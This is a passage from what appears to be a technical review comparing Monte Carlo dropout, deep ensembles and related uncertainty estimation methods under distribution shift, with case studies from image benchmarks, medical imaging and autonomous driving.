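An estimator might predict well on average even if its uncertainty doesn't rise when the data change. In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained models on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten others and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics than on the familiar ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the ensemble, because it averaged ten networks while dropout averaged only five passes.

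High entropy on unfamiliar inputs doesn't by itself show that a method distinguishes them from familiar ones. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods, but it flattens every prediction, including those on ordinary images. On MNIST, most methods were confident even on letters.

Gopal reanalysed the CIFAR-10 ensemble and dropout models from the benchmark and was more favourable to both. The reanalysis asks whether a model's calibration error is larger than the model itself would expect, using a posterior predictive check:

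1. Pick one ensemble member at random and draw an invented label for every image from its predicted probabilities. For dropout, use one random mask for all the images.
2. Compute the calibration error of the whole ensemble on these invented labels.
3. Repeat this many times to get a range of errors.
4. Compute the calibration error on the real labels. The model passes if this value lies inside the range.

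Suppose two networks predict "cat" for every image in a set, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The ensemble averages their probabilities, so its confidence is 0.7. Accuracy will be 90% if the first network's probabilities are correct and 50% if the second's are. The ensemble's calibration error is 0.2 in both cases, so a measured error of about 0.2 passes the check and an error of zero fails it.

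Gopal used 50 networks or 50 masks and first fitted a separate temperature to each on part of the test set. On images with zoom blur, calibration error grew considerably with severity but stayed within the expected range for both methods. Both failed the calibration check on some other corruptions, such as shot noise and Gaussian noise. The result also depends on assuming that one member is correct for the whole dataset. When Gopal drew a different member for each image, the ensemble passed the calibration check on 16 of the 19 corruptions at the lowest severity but only 2 at the highest.

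A rising calibration error therefore doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty estimates fail to reflect its limits. However, the check can be very lenient, because the range widens as members disagree more. In Gopal's tests on ordinary tabular data, dropout's 95% intervals for a power plant's output contained only 59% of the true values, yet dropout passed the check on this figure in all 20 runs, so passing doesn't mean that the intervals are reliable enough for making decisions.

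In *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) later found that the ranking of dropout and ensembles can depend on the type of shift. They trained networks to outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, then tested them on blurred and rotated brain scans, on abdominal MRI scans after training on CT, and on kidney scans with rectangles blanked out. Each method made 20 predictions, and the uncertainty score was predictive entropy averaged over the region of interest.

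On blurred and rotated brain scans, the ensemble was confidently wrong while dropout was much more uncertain. The ensemble was more uncertain than dropout on the other two shifts, which were blanked-out scans and a change from CT to MRI. However, no method became very uncertain on the change to MRI, and dropout was even more confident than a single network on the blanked-out scans.

The dropout rate may explain part of this reversal. Javanbakhat and colleagues used a rate of 0.2 on the brain scans, where dropout did well, and 0.05 on the others, where it did not. They kept the rate low to protect accuracy. On the abdominal scans, raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0.863 to 0.811. The ensemble failed because its members' outputs were highly correlated, even though each network had started from different random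 weights.

The most consistent method in this study was cyclical stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during one training run, adds noise to the updates and saves a network at the end of each cycle. It gave high entropy on most shifts, and its samples were less correlated. But it was less accurate on ordinary scans, with a Dice score of 0.83 on the abdominal data compared with 0.88 for the ensemble, and some of the higher uncertainty is to be expected from a less accurate model. The study compared how uncertain the methods were on shifted scans, so it doesn't show how well any of them separated correctly outlined regions from wrong ones.

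### Ranking individual errors

Ovadia and colleagues came closest to testing error detection when they measured accuracy among predictions above a given confidence. On images, ensembles and dropout were more accurate at high confidence than the other methods. Ensembles were also best on a genetic test, in which networks trained on ten classes of bacteria received DNA from those classes and from 60 unknown ones. Even so, fewer than 65% of the ensembles' predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. Many of the errors were on unknown classes, so this test mixes error detection with out-of-distribution detection.

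Weiss and Tonella tested error rejection more directly. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with 50 networks in each ensemble, and used eight pretrained EfficientNet classifiers for ImageNet. For each score, they set a threshold on ordinary validation images that would reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions, then applied it to ordinary and corrupted test images. They then took the harmonic mean of the accuracy of the accepted predictions and the share accepted.

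The table shows the results on corrupted images at the 10% threshold. Each cell gives the accuracy among accepted predictions, followed by the share accepted. Variation ratio is the share of members that predict a different class from the ensemble.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 96% / 49% | 89% / 82% | 97% / 70% | 75% / 54% |
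| Dropout, averaged softmax | 96% / 49% | 90% / 83% | 98% / 65% | 76% / 52% |
| Ensemble, averaged softmax | 96% / 46% | 93% / 83% | 99% / 63% | – |
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 91% / 65% | 93% / 83% | 97% / 74% | – |

No method was best in every setting. Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of method and score on the three smaller datasets. The ensemble with variation ratio had the best average rank, 2.83, but the ensemble's averaged softmax had an average rank of 6.31, about the same as the single network's softmax at 6.22. The dropout scores had average ranks between 6.11 and 7.33.

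Part of variation ratio's success comes from accepting more predictions. With 50 members, it can take only a limited number of values, so a threshold can miss its target rejection rate. At the 10% setting, it rejected 5% of ordinary MNIST digits, while the ensemble's other scores rejected about 12%. On corrupted digits, it accepted far more predictions, but 9% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the averaged softmax. The harmonic mean favors this trade-off, but someone worried about confident errors might not. On traffic signs, however, variation ratio did improve on the single network, accepting more images at the same accuracy.

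On CIFAR-10, rejection cut the ensemble's error rate from 13% to 7% and the single network's from 18% to 11%. The proportional reductions are similar, so the ensemble's advantage came mainly from its more accurate classifier. Jaeger and colleagues found the same for dropout on corrupted CIFAR-10.

The shifts also differed in strength. The single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82% with and without corruption, and on traffic signs it fell only from 79% to 78%. It fell much further on MNIST, from 97% to 76%, and on ImageNet, from 74% to 50%. On these two datasets, dropout performed practically the same as softmax confidence. This result differs from the 2019 ranking of dropout above a single network, but the two studies measured different things, and dropout can improve calibration without finding more errors.

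### Pretrained models and current training

Most of the evidence that ensembles beat dropout comes from convolutional networks trained from random weights, as in the January 2026 test by Zamyatin and colleagues.

Pretrained transformers could change the order, because fine-tuned copies of one model may vary too little and dropout may reduce a pretrained model's accuracy.

The length of training also affects calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues found that it is often best early in training and then worsens while accuracy improves only slightly. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late checkpoint, but expected calibration error more than doubled, from 0.028 to 0.063. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, and the error rose from 0.024 to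 0.031.

One way to reduce a model's calibration error is to save a copy from early in training and penalise the final model for moving too far from that copy's predictions. A second penalty uses the similarity between each example's early features and the average features of every class. On CIFAR-100, this method reduced the calibration error of a fine-tuned vision transformer from 0.096 to 0.009 with almost no loss of accuracy. A single transformer can therefore be very well calibrated on unshifted data without sampling.

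The improvement was smaller under shift. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on an easy set of school science questions and tested it on questions about everyday common sense. Its calibration error was 0.254 with ordinary training and 0.125 with their method, while accuracy was about 72% and 73%. Not all miscalibration on a new dataset comes from shift. With ordinary training, the model's calibration error on a harder set of science questions was 0.183 after training on the easy set and still 0.172 after training on the hard set itself.

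Xie and colleagues did not test Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles, so their results can't show which is better for transformers. The closest comparison is a single model trained to imitate two teacher models. Its error on the common-sense questions was 0.218, lower than with ordinary training but higher than with their own method. This result doesn't show how well averaging several models at prediction time would work.

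The findings of Xie and colleagues show that a fair comparison would need to control how long the single model trains. If it trains well past its best-calibrated point, averaging several such models may seem to fix poor calibration that stopping earlier would have avoided. The single model should therefore have a well-chosen stopping point and a fitted temperature before anyone compares it with dropout or an ensemble. The comparison should also report failure-detection AUROC, since Xie and colleagues measured only calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

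## Medical imaging

Developers usually train a diagnostic model on images from a few hospitals, but images from another hospital can differ. Its scanner may come from another manufacturer or have a lower resolution, and its pathology laboratory may prepare and stain tissue differently. Its patients may also differ, for instance if a cancer subtype that was rare in the training data is common among them. The correct answer can change too, because experts at different hospitals follow different guidelines for outlining lesions.

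The usual plan is to send uncertain cases to a clinician. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on imaging, and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common way to measure uncertainty. In one of these studies, Leibig and colleagues used it when detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in a collection of nearly 90,000 retinal photographs. When they referred the most uncertain 20% of decisions for further inspection, the model detected more than 85% of the diseased cases. A hospital needs to know whether these uncertainty estimates still identify errors when the images come from somewhere else.

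### Breast cancer metastases at a second hospital

In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained five ResNet-18 networks to detect breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node images. They trained the networks on slides from two Dutch medical centres and tested them on patches from other slides in the same Dutch collection and from a medical centre in Sweden.

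The comparison covered 50 dropout passes, an ensemble of all five networks, and test-time augmentation with 50 altered copies of each patch. The alterations included flips, rotations, blur, noise, and changes in size and colour. Test-time augmentation requires no change to the network or its training, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product whose internals are locked.

The baseline was a single network's softmax confidence. With a probability threshold of 0.5 for labelling a patch as tumour, it detected the network's errors with an AUROC of 0.798 on the Dutch patches and 0.779 on the Swedish ones. The table gives the AUROC of the other methods at the same threshold.

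| Score | Dutch, dropout | Dutch, ensemble | Dutch, augmentation | Swedish, dropout | Swedish, ensemble | Swedish, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged softmax confidence | 0.626 | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.622 | 0.791 | 0.788 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.626 | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.588 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| Mutual information | 0.626 | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.592 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| Variance | 0.627 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.768 | 0.764 |

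On the Dutch patches, the ensemble and test-time augmentation beat the baseline with every score, by 0.01 to 0.03. On the Swedish patches, they beat it only with averaged softmax confidence, and by only about 0.01. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues conclude that this score is more robust to the shift than the others.

That conclusion is doubtful. With two classes, averaged confidence and predictive entropy both depend only on how far the average tumour probability is from 0.5, so they should rank the patches identically and have the same AUROC, as they do in the Dutch columns. The difference in the Swedish columns probably comes from an error in calculating one of the two measures. If the entropy figures are correct, no method beat a single network's softmax confidence at the Swedish hospital.

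The dropout results are also strange. Averaging many dropout passes should rank predictions much as the full network does, and Jaeger and colleagues found almost no difference in AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10. The fall from 0.798 to 0.626 may therefore reflect a problem with this set-up. The networks had a single dropout layer, just before the logits, with a rate of 0.5. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that this rate may not suit their network but think another rate would be unlikely to make dropout the best method.

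They also report that uncertainty detected "between 70 and 90% of the mispredictions", which seems to be a misreading of AUROC values between 0.7 and 0.9. The share of errors that a flag catches depends on how many correct predictions the clinicians are willing to review, so an AUROC of 0.79 doesn't mean that the flag catches 79% of the errors.

Here too, AUROC could improve while the classifier got worse. Raising the probability needed to call a patch a tumour from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the baseline's AUROC on the Swedish patches from 0.779 to 0.850, but reduced its accuracy from 91.8% to 88.9%. The extra errors were tumours the network was unsure about, so they were easy to flag.

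Pocevičiūtė and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same task, in which Thagaard and colleagues changed the hospital, the organ and the type of cancer. Ensembles did considerably better than dropout on most measures, but mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, was better at detecting squamous cell carcinoma.

### A rare subtype

Changing the tumour type reduced performance far more than changing the country. About 70% of breast cancers are ductal and about 10% are lobular carcinomas, which spread through tissue in less obvious patterns. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues took 3,480 Swedish tumour patches of each subtype and combined each group with the same 3,480 healthy patches.

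| Tumour subtype | Accuracy | AUROC, single network | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal | 93.9% | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Lobular | 82.3% | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.669 |

The network made almost three times as many errors on the lobular set, and its uncertainty was much worse at detecting them. Because the healthy patches were the same in both sets, the additional errors must be lobular tumours that the network classified as healthy. The low AUROC suggests that it was often confident in these errors. The ensemble improved the AUROC by only 0.015, so its members probably missed many of the same tumours.

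This is a serious problem for a hospital that relies on the flag to refer cases to a pathologist, because patients with an underrepresented cancer are more likely to get a wrong result and less likely to have it referred. An average over all patients would hide much of this, since lobular cancers are a small share of cases.

### Detecting a new hospital without detecting the errors

The gap between detecting a shift and detecting errors also appears in ultrasound. In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues predicted cardiovascular risk from ultrasound images of the carotid artery. They trained their models on part of a collection of 1,378 images and tested them on the rest and on 87 images from Attikon University Hospital.

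Their dropout model added three new layers with dropout to a frozen pretrained network and made 110 passes. Their ensemble combined three different pretrained architectures, so it wasn't a deep ensemble in the usual sense. All values in the table are AUROCs.

| Task | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risk, familiar images | 0.595 | 0.649 |
| Predicting risk, Attikon images | 0.626 | 0.467 |
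| Finding errors, familiar images | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Finding errors, Attikon images | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Telling Attikon images from familiar ones | 0.793 | 0.787 |

Both methods gave the Attikon images higher uncertainty, but neither was useful for finding errors among them. With only 87 images, their AUROCs of 0.547 and 0.445 are indistinguishable from chance. Sarafi and colleagues recommend dropout for settings where the data may shift, mainly because it was better at recognising unfamiliar images. In an extra test on unrelated breast ultrasound images, dropout reached 0.959 and the ensemble 0.764. A clinic could use such a score to detect that its images differ from the training data, but would still have to check every prediction.

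The two carotid datasets also define risk differently. In the training data, high-risk patients had a cardiovascular event by the start of the study or within three years, and they accounted for 27% of images. At Attikon, high-risk patients had symptoms or an artery narrowed by more than 70%, and they accounted for 77% of images. The models were therefore tested on a somewhat different label from the one they were trained to predict, and no uncertainty score computed from the images could detect that difference.

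### Outlining multiple sclerosis lesions

Many medical models do segmentation, which means labelling every pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan), for example to outline a tumour before radiotherapy. Dropout and ensembles produce a probability for each voxel, so they can show which parts of an outline are uncertain.

In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) studied distribution shift in MRI scans of brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis. They trained networks on 33 scans from France and the Netherlands, then tested them on scans from the training sites and from Ljubljana and Lausanne. The sites differed in their scanners, image resolution and guidelines for outlining lesions. The number of experts who outlined each scan also varied by site, from two to seven, so part of any fall in accuracy may reflect different labelling.

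The main measure of accuracy is a version of the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines. The ordinary score tends to be higher for patients with larger lesions, and this version corrects for that. To judge accuracy and uncertainty together, Malinin and colleagues replaced the predicted labels with the correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the resulting error curve. This area is small if the model makes few errors or makes most of them where it is uncertain.

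The table compares a convolutional U-Net with UNETR, which adds a transformer. Each deep ensemble has five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout uses five passes.

| Model | Dice, familiar sites | Dice, Lausanne | Error area, familiar sites | Error area, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net, deep ensemble | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| U-Net trained with dropout, one pass | 63.9% | 54.4% | 2.66 | 9.71 |
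| U-Net trained with dropout, five passes | 61.8% | 50.1% | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| UNETR, single | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| UNETR, deep ensemble | 71.4% | 59.5% | 0.63 | 2.88 |

Every model lost more than nine points of accuracy on the Lausanne data, and ensembling recovered only a little of this. Across all four test sets, including Ljubljana, ensembling raised the Dice score by 1.2 to 1.7 points for U-Net and by 1.3 to 2.7 points for UNETR.

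Training with dropout made the U-Net less accurate, and sampling with dropout at prediction time lowered its accuracy further on the sets in the table. Malinin and colleagues suggest that training was unstable or that the network was too small for a dropout rate of 50%. Even so, the five dropout passes had a smaller error area than the single pass, so their uncertainty must have matched the errors better.

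The deep ensembles had the smallest error areas, but some of their improvement over single networks may come from using a different uncertainty score. Single networks used entropy, while dropout and ensembles used reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement.

### From voxels to one score per scan

A radiologist usually has to accept or reject the whole outline on a scan before anyone uses it to measure a tumour or plan radiotherapy. A hospital can't tell which scans to check from a map of uncertain voxels, so the system needs to give each scan a single uncertainty score.

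The average uncertainty over all voxels in a scan depends on the size of the segmented object, because models tend to be unsure mainly about the edges of an outline. Suppose that only the outermost layer of voxels is uncertain, with a value of 0.5 each. This layer has 488 voxels in a cube-shaped organ 10 voxels wide and 2,168 in one 20 voxels wide. Averaged over the whole scan, the larger organ's uncertainty is 4.4 times as high, although the model is equally unsure about both edges. Averaging only over the voxels inside the outline reverses the bias. The smaller organ then scores 0.24 and the larger one 0.14, because the outermost layer makes up a larger share of the smaller organ.

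Comparing complete outlines avoids much of this. If $S_m$ is the set of voxels that ensemble member $m$ labels as part of the organ, the average Dice score between pairs of members is

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<n}\frac{2\,|S_m \cap S_n|}{|S_m|+|S_n|}$$

The Dice score measures overlap relative to the size of the outlines. Two outlines of 1,000 voxels that share 900 have a score of 0.9, as do two outlines of 10 voxels that share 9. If one ensemble member marks a small lesion and another marks nothing, their score is 0, whereas an average over the whole scan would barely change.

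In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) compared this pairwise score with other ways of combining voxel uncertainties and with methods that judge the whole image directly. They tested the methods on five public datasets of three-dimensional scans with realistic shifts. The pairwise Dice score consistently did best, and they recommend it as a simple baseline for future studies.

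Zenk and colleagues measured risk as a continuous quantity, such as one minus the Dice score, because few applications have a natural cutoff between good and bad outlines. They used risk and coverage rather than rank correlation, another common measure, because rank correlation can be misleading. If four scans have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, swapping the first two in the confidence ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount as swapping the last two, although only the first swap puts a much worse outline ahead of a good one. They also advise against testing on artificially damaged outlines, because an ensemble's disagreement applies only to outlines its own members produce.

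Like other measures of disagreement, the pairwise score misses errors that every member makes. It is also undefined when no member finds anything. If the software treats this case as perfect agreement, a lesion that every member missed will look like a confident negative result.

### What five scores did on 67 patients

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of predictions. Five networks give 10 pairs, but 300 predictions give 44,850. In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2023) considered that too many to compute in practice. They outlined throat tumours on combined PET and CT scans and compared five scores that needed less computation.

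The first score was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted tumour volumes divided by their mean. It is easy to compute but ignores location, so two outlines of equal volume in different places count as perfect agreement. Three more scores averaged the predictive entropy, the mean entropy of the individual predictions, or the mutual information over the voxels inside the outline. The fifth estimated the expected Dice error from the model's probabilities.

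Sahlsten and colleagues trained on 224 scans and tested on 67 from another hospital. They compared an ensemble of five ordinary networks with an ensemble of five dropout networks that made 60 passes each. The two ensembles performed similarly, but the choice of uncertainty score mattered a lot. In a simulated referral process modelled on the diabetic retinopathy benchmark of Band and colleagues, they removed the most uncertain patients first and measured the quality of the remaining outlines. Ranking patients by the coefficient of variation worked best. When they used mean individual entropy, the dropout ensemble's remaining outlines were at one point worse than the full set, after about 35% of patients had been removed.

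They also tested a fixed threshold, counting an outline as inaccurate if its Dice score was below 0.61, the typical agreement between experts. For the dropout ensemble, the coefficient of variation correctly classified the outlines on 58 of the 67 scans, and mean individual entropy did so on 39. The results for each group can be worked out from the published percentages.

| Decision rule | Scans flagged | Inaccurate outlines flagged, out of 12 | Right decisions, out of 67 |
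|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 5 | 4 | 58 |
| Mean individual entropy | 34 | 9 | 39 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The best score therefore gave only slightly more right decisions than no flag at all, and it missed eight of the twelve inaccurate outlines. Mean individual entropy caught nine but led to 25 unnecessary reviews. Counting right decisions gives equal weight to a missed error and an unnecessary review, which are unlikely to be equally bad in radiotherapy.

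Thresholds also failed to carry over to the new hospital. Sahlsten and colleagues set them on the training hospitals' validation scans to correspond to a Dice score of 0.85. At the outside hospital, the threshold on the coefficient of variation accepted 47 of the dropout ensemble's 67 outlines, while the threshold on mean individual entropy accepted none. The 47 accepted outlines had an average Dice score of 0.77, which was better than the 0.72 for all 67 but well short of 0.85.

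Even these results may be optimistic, because every scan given to the model had been cropped around the expert's tumour outline. In routine use, the model would also have to find the tumour, and it could fail at that step too.

### Failures that averaging removes

An ensemble can prevent bad outlines as well as flag them. Petrov, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs*, trained 8 to 16 networks for each of 21 organs in CT scans and tested them on images from a separate clinical trial. The average improvement was modest. For the pancreas, which had 16 networks, the Dice score rose from 0.757 to 0.779. The greatest distance between the predicted and true boundaries fell by almost half, because averaging removed stray regions that only a few networks had marked.

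Petrov and colleagues called a result catastrophic if it was among the worst 5% for that organ on any of four measures. This definition is relative, so a "catastrophic" outline of an easy organ such as the liver might still be usable. At least one network produced a catastrophic result on about 12% of the test images. The averaged outline avoided a catastrophic result on 68% to 100% of these images, depending on the measure. Ensembles of four networks prevented these failures almost as well as ensembles of 16.

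The researchers also continued training individual pancreas networks and averaged each network's weights along the way. The averaged networks failed just as before. This supports Fort and colleagues' finding that independent training runs provide variety that a single run can't.

The study didn't test an uncertainty score, but its results suggest a problem with the pairwise Dice score. If one of four networks fails badly, the networks disagree and the score flags the scan, even though the averaged outline may be fine. A clinician would then review some scans whose outlines the ensemble had already corrected.

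### Adapting to a new scanner

Test-time adaptation seems well suited to hospitals, because a new scanner affects every image similarly and unlabelled scans are plentiful. But the medical experiments described here used fixed models, so they can't show whether adaptation makes errors easier or harder to find. Results on ordinary photographs give some reason for caution.

Recalculating batch statistics worked poorly on those photographs when a few classes dominated each batch. Hospitals could face the same problem, because the mix of diagnoses often changes along with the scanner, as it did at Attikon.

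Three-dimensional scans also use a lot of memory, which keeps batches small. Petrov and colleagues could fit only one cropped scan on each graphics processor during training, and statistics from so few patients would be noisy.

### Recent studies and the clinician's decision

Medical studies continue to combine these methods. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (October 2026) combined three small networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The system was about 99% accurate on 3,205 images from 16 patients not seen in training. It was 94% accurate on 2,000 images from an outside collection, with the classes merged into five types.

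Their risk-coverage curve provides no evidence that uncertain predictions are more likely to be wrong. They define risk as one minus coverage, which makes the curve a straight line for any model, however good its uncertainty estimates are. Their description of individual mistakes is more informative. Many uncertain predictions were for atypical cells or badly stained images that experts also found difficult. The few errors made with high confidence often involved unusual images that the training data didn't contain, such as two overlapping cells.

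Other researchers want to avoid the extra computation that repeated predictions require. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, Güneş (2026) estimates uncertainty in a single pass by tracking how variance builds up inside the network, which adds 9.5% to the running time. Güneş presents the method as a proof of concept and calls for tests on larger, independent datasets before clinical use. Two of the four datasets used to test it consist of images only 28 pixels wide.

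Referral also relies on the untested assumption that the clinician will correct the errors in flagged cases. Sahlsten and colleagues simulated referral by removing uncertain patients from the calculation, so no clinician reviewed a flagged outline. Loftus and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers had rarely used uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients. Malinin and colleagues say it is unclear how to show voxel uncertainty to clinicians without distracting them, or how to judge the result in a clinical trial.

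Flagging an outline achieves nothing if the clinician approves it anyway. Clinicians might also check unflagged scans less carefully than before. This would be especially dangerous for patients with lobular tumours, because the network missed many of these tumours with low uncertainty.

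## Driving

A car has only seconds to react to a warning, whereas a radiologist can look at a flagged scan an hour later. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds. The software must compute its uncertainty within a fraction of a second, and early enough for the car to brake or a person to take over.

Driving data shift often. Rain, fog, snow and darkness change what a camera records, and some objects on the road never appeared in the training data. A new city has different signs, vehicles and road layouts. According to *Shifts* (2021), the predecessor of the medical *Shifts 2.0*, companies usually keep their cars in a few places because starting in a new one is expensive, so they often face a shift when they expand.

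A driving system has to recognise objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. Engineers can measure uncertainty at each step or for the system as a whole. The studies below use recorded data and simulators, and none of them tested a car that acted on an uncertainty score on a real road.

### Recognising objects in bad weather

An object detector has to name each object and draw a box around it. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, 2024) trained separate networks for these two tasks to see how a shift affects each. They cut about 25,000 training images out of BDD100K, a collection of street scenes from US cities. Each image showed one main object from one of seven classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights.

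The test data consisted of images similar to the training data, the same images with simulated rain and fog, and real photographs from other sources. The photographs included street scenes from Karlsruhe, Germany, and from Canadian drives in bad weather, mostly snow. The tests also included 438 corner cases, such as concrete mixers and seated people, which belong to a known class but look unlike its training examples. The table compares a single network, an ensemble of five, and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes. All use ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of three architectures.

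| Test images | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Canadian weather, real | 92.8% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Corner cases, real | 89.5% | 91.3% | 85.4% | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Heavy fog, simulated | 83.0% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
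| Heavy rain, simulated | 72.9% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

The ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated on all four shifts in the table. Dropout was less accurate than the single network on three of them. Diet and colleagues say dropout usually improves accuracy slightly, except in heavy rain and heavy fog, but it also lost four points on corner cases.

The single network had a higher calibration error on corner cases than in heavy rain, even though it classified far more of the corner cases correctly. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the set of corner cases is small. Still, a monitor that only measures weather conditions would miss the calibration error on corner cases.

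The real weather looks much milder than the simulated weather, but the comparison is uneven. The Canadian images contain only cars and pedestrians, which makes classification easier. The training data also included almost 2,000 images with snow and only 36 with fog, so the networks had already seen plenty of snow. The simulated rain may not closely resemble real rain. Diet and colleagues also cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones.

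They measured accuracy and calibration, so the results don't show how well any of these methods ranked wrong classifications above right ones.

### What uncertainty means for a box

A detector can classify an object as a lorry with high confidence but still be uncertain about where its edges are. In this study, each box had four coordinates, the x and y values of its top-left and bottom-right corners. An ensemble or a set of dropout passes gives several values for each coordinate, and their variance measures the uncertainty about the corresponding edge.

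This variance can be much too small. Suppose five networks place the left edge of a car at pixels 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels. If the true edge is at pixel 106, the error is 6 pixels, or more than nine standard deviations. The single ConvNeXt network was off by 5.5 pixels on average in images 256 pixels wide, so an error of this size would be ordinary.

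Predictions for a coordinate are calibrated if 30% of the true values fall below the predicted 30% point, and likewise for other percentages. The ensemble's average gap between predicted and observed fractions was 0.299 on familiar images and between 0.267 and 0.344 on the shifted sets. Intervals of almost no width would give a gap of about 0.25 if the true edges fell equally often on either side of the prediction, so a planner could not have used the ensemble's spread as a safety margin. Dropout did better, with gaps of 0.171 on familiar images and 0.182 to 0.296 on shifted ones.

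The ensemble estimated the error in its boxes less accurately than dropout did, but its boxes overlapped more with the true ones on every test set. In heavy rain, for example, the shared area was 76.8% of the combined area for the ensemble and 73.9% for dropout.

A single dropout layer just after the feature extractor worked well for classification but badly for predicting boxes, which needed dropout closer to the output.

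### Objects without a box

Every image in this study contained an object that the networks had to classify and draw a box around, so they could never miss one. A real detector searches a whole street scene, proposes many boxes and discards those with low confidence, and the system computes uncertainty only for the boxes that remain. A pedestrian without a box therefore has no class probabilities or variance, and the planner receives the same output as for an empty pavement. Houben and colleagues note that some researchers define corner cases as situations in which a detector misses a relevant object.

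Missed objects can make a scene look less uncertain. Suppose a detector finds three cars with entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.4. If fog thickens and the detector's confidence in the third car falls below the threshold, the average drops to 0.15.

This effect may explain some of Müller and colleagues' results on photographs of everyday objects in bad weather. When they ran the RT-DETR detector with dropout, average precision fell from 0.449 on ordinary photographs to 0.393, while average entropy rose by less than 1%. With Faster R-CNN, precision fell from 0.270 to 0.168 and entropy rose by 38%. Müller and colleagues attribute RT-DETR's small rise in entropy to overconfidence. The photographs were not taken from cars, so the figures for road scenes could differ.

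Their ranking measure also ignores missed objects, because it is based on the share of retained boxes that are correct. On a street with ten cars, if a detector finds eight and adds two false boxes, 80% of its boxes are correct. A more cautious detector that finds only the four easiest cars scores 100%. In one bad-weather photograph, DropBlock, which had the best ranking on RT-DETR, suppressed some cars that the other dropout methods found.

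An ensemble can expose a missed object if some of its members detect it and the software counts the other members' failure to detect it as disagreement. When every member misses the object, the system needs other evidence, such as a radar echo or a detection of the same object a moment earlier.

### Predicting where vehicles will go

A car needs time to change speed, so it has to predict the movements of the vehicles around it. The motion-prediction part of *Shifts* contains 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. The model receives a detailed map and the first five seconds of each ten-second scene, and predicts the remaining five. The training scenes come from Moscow, and the shifted test scenes, which include rain and snow, come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. OATML's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021), a blog post from the Oxford group involved in the project, describes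 the task as going from clear days in Moscow to snowy days in Ann Arbor.

The baselines were two network designs, each tested alone and as an ensemble of five. A model could propose up to five paths, and one measure of error was the average distance between the best of these and the real path. For the simpler design, ensembling reduced this error from 1.084 to 1.014 on shifted scenes. A single network's error on familiar scenes was 0.829, so ensembling removed only part of the increase under shift.

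The uncertainty scores were almost useless for detecting the shift. Their AUROC for telling the new cities from Moscow was between 0.509 and 0.528, and the ensembles did slightly worse than the single networks.

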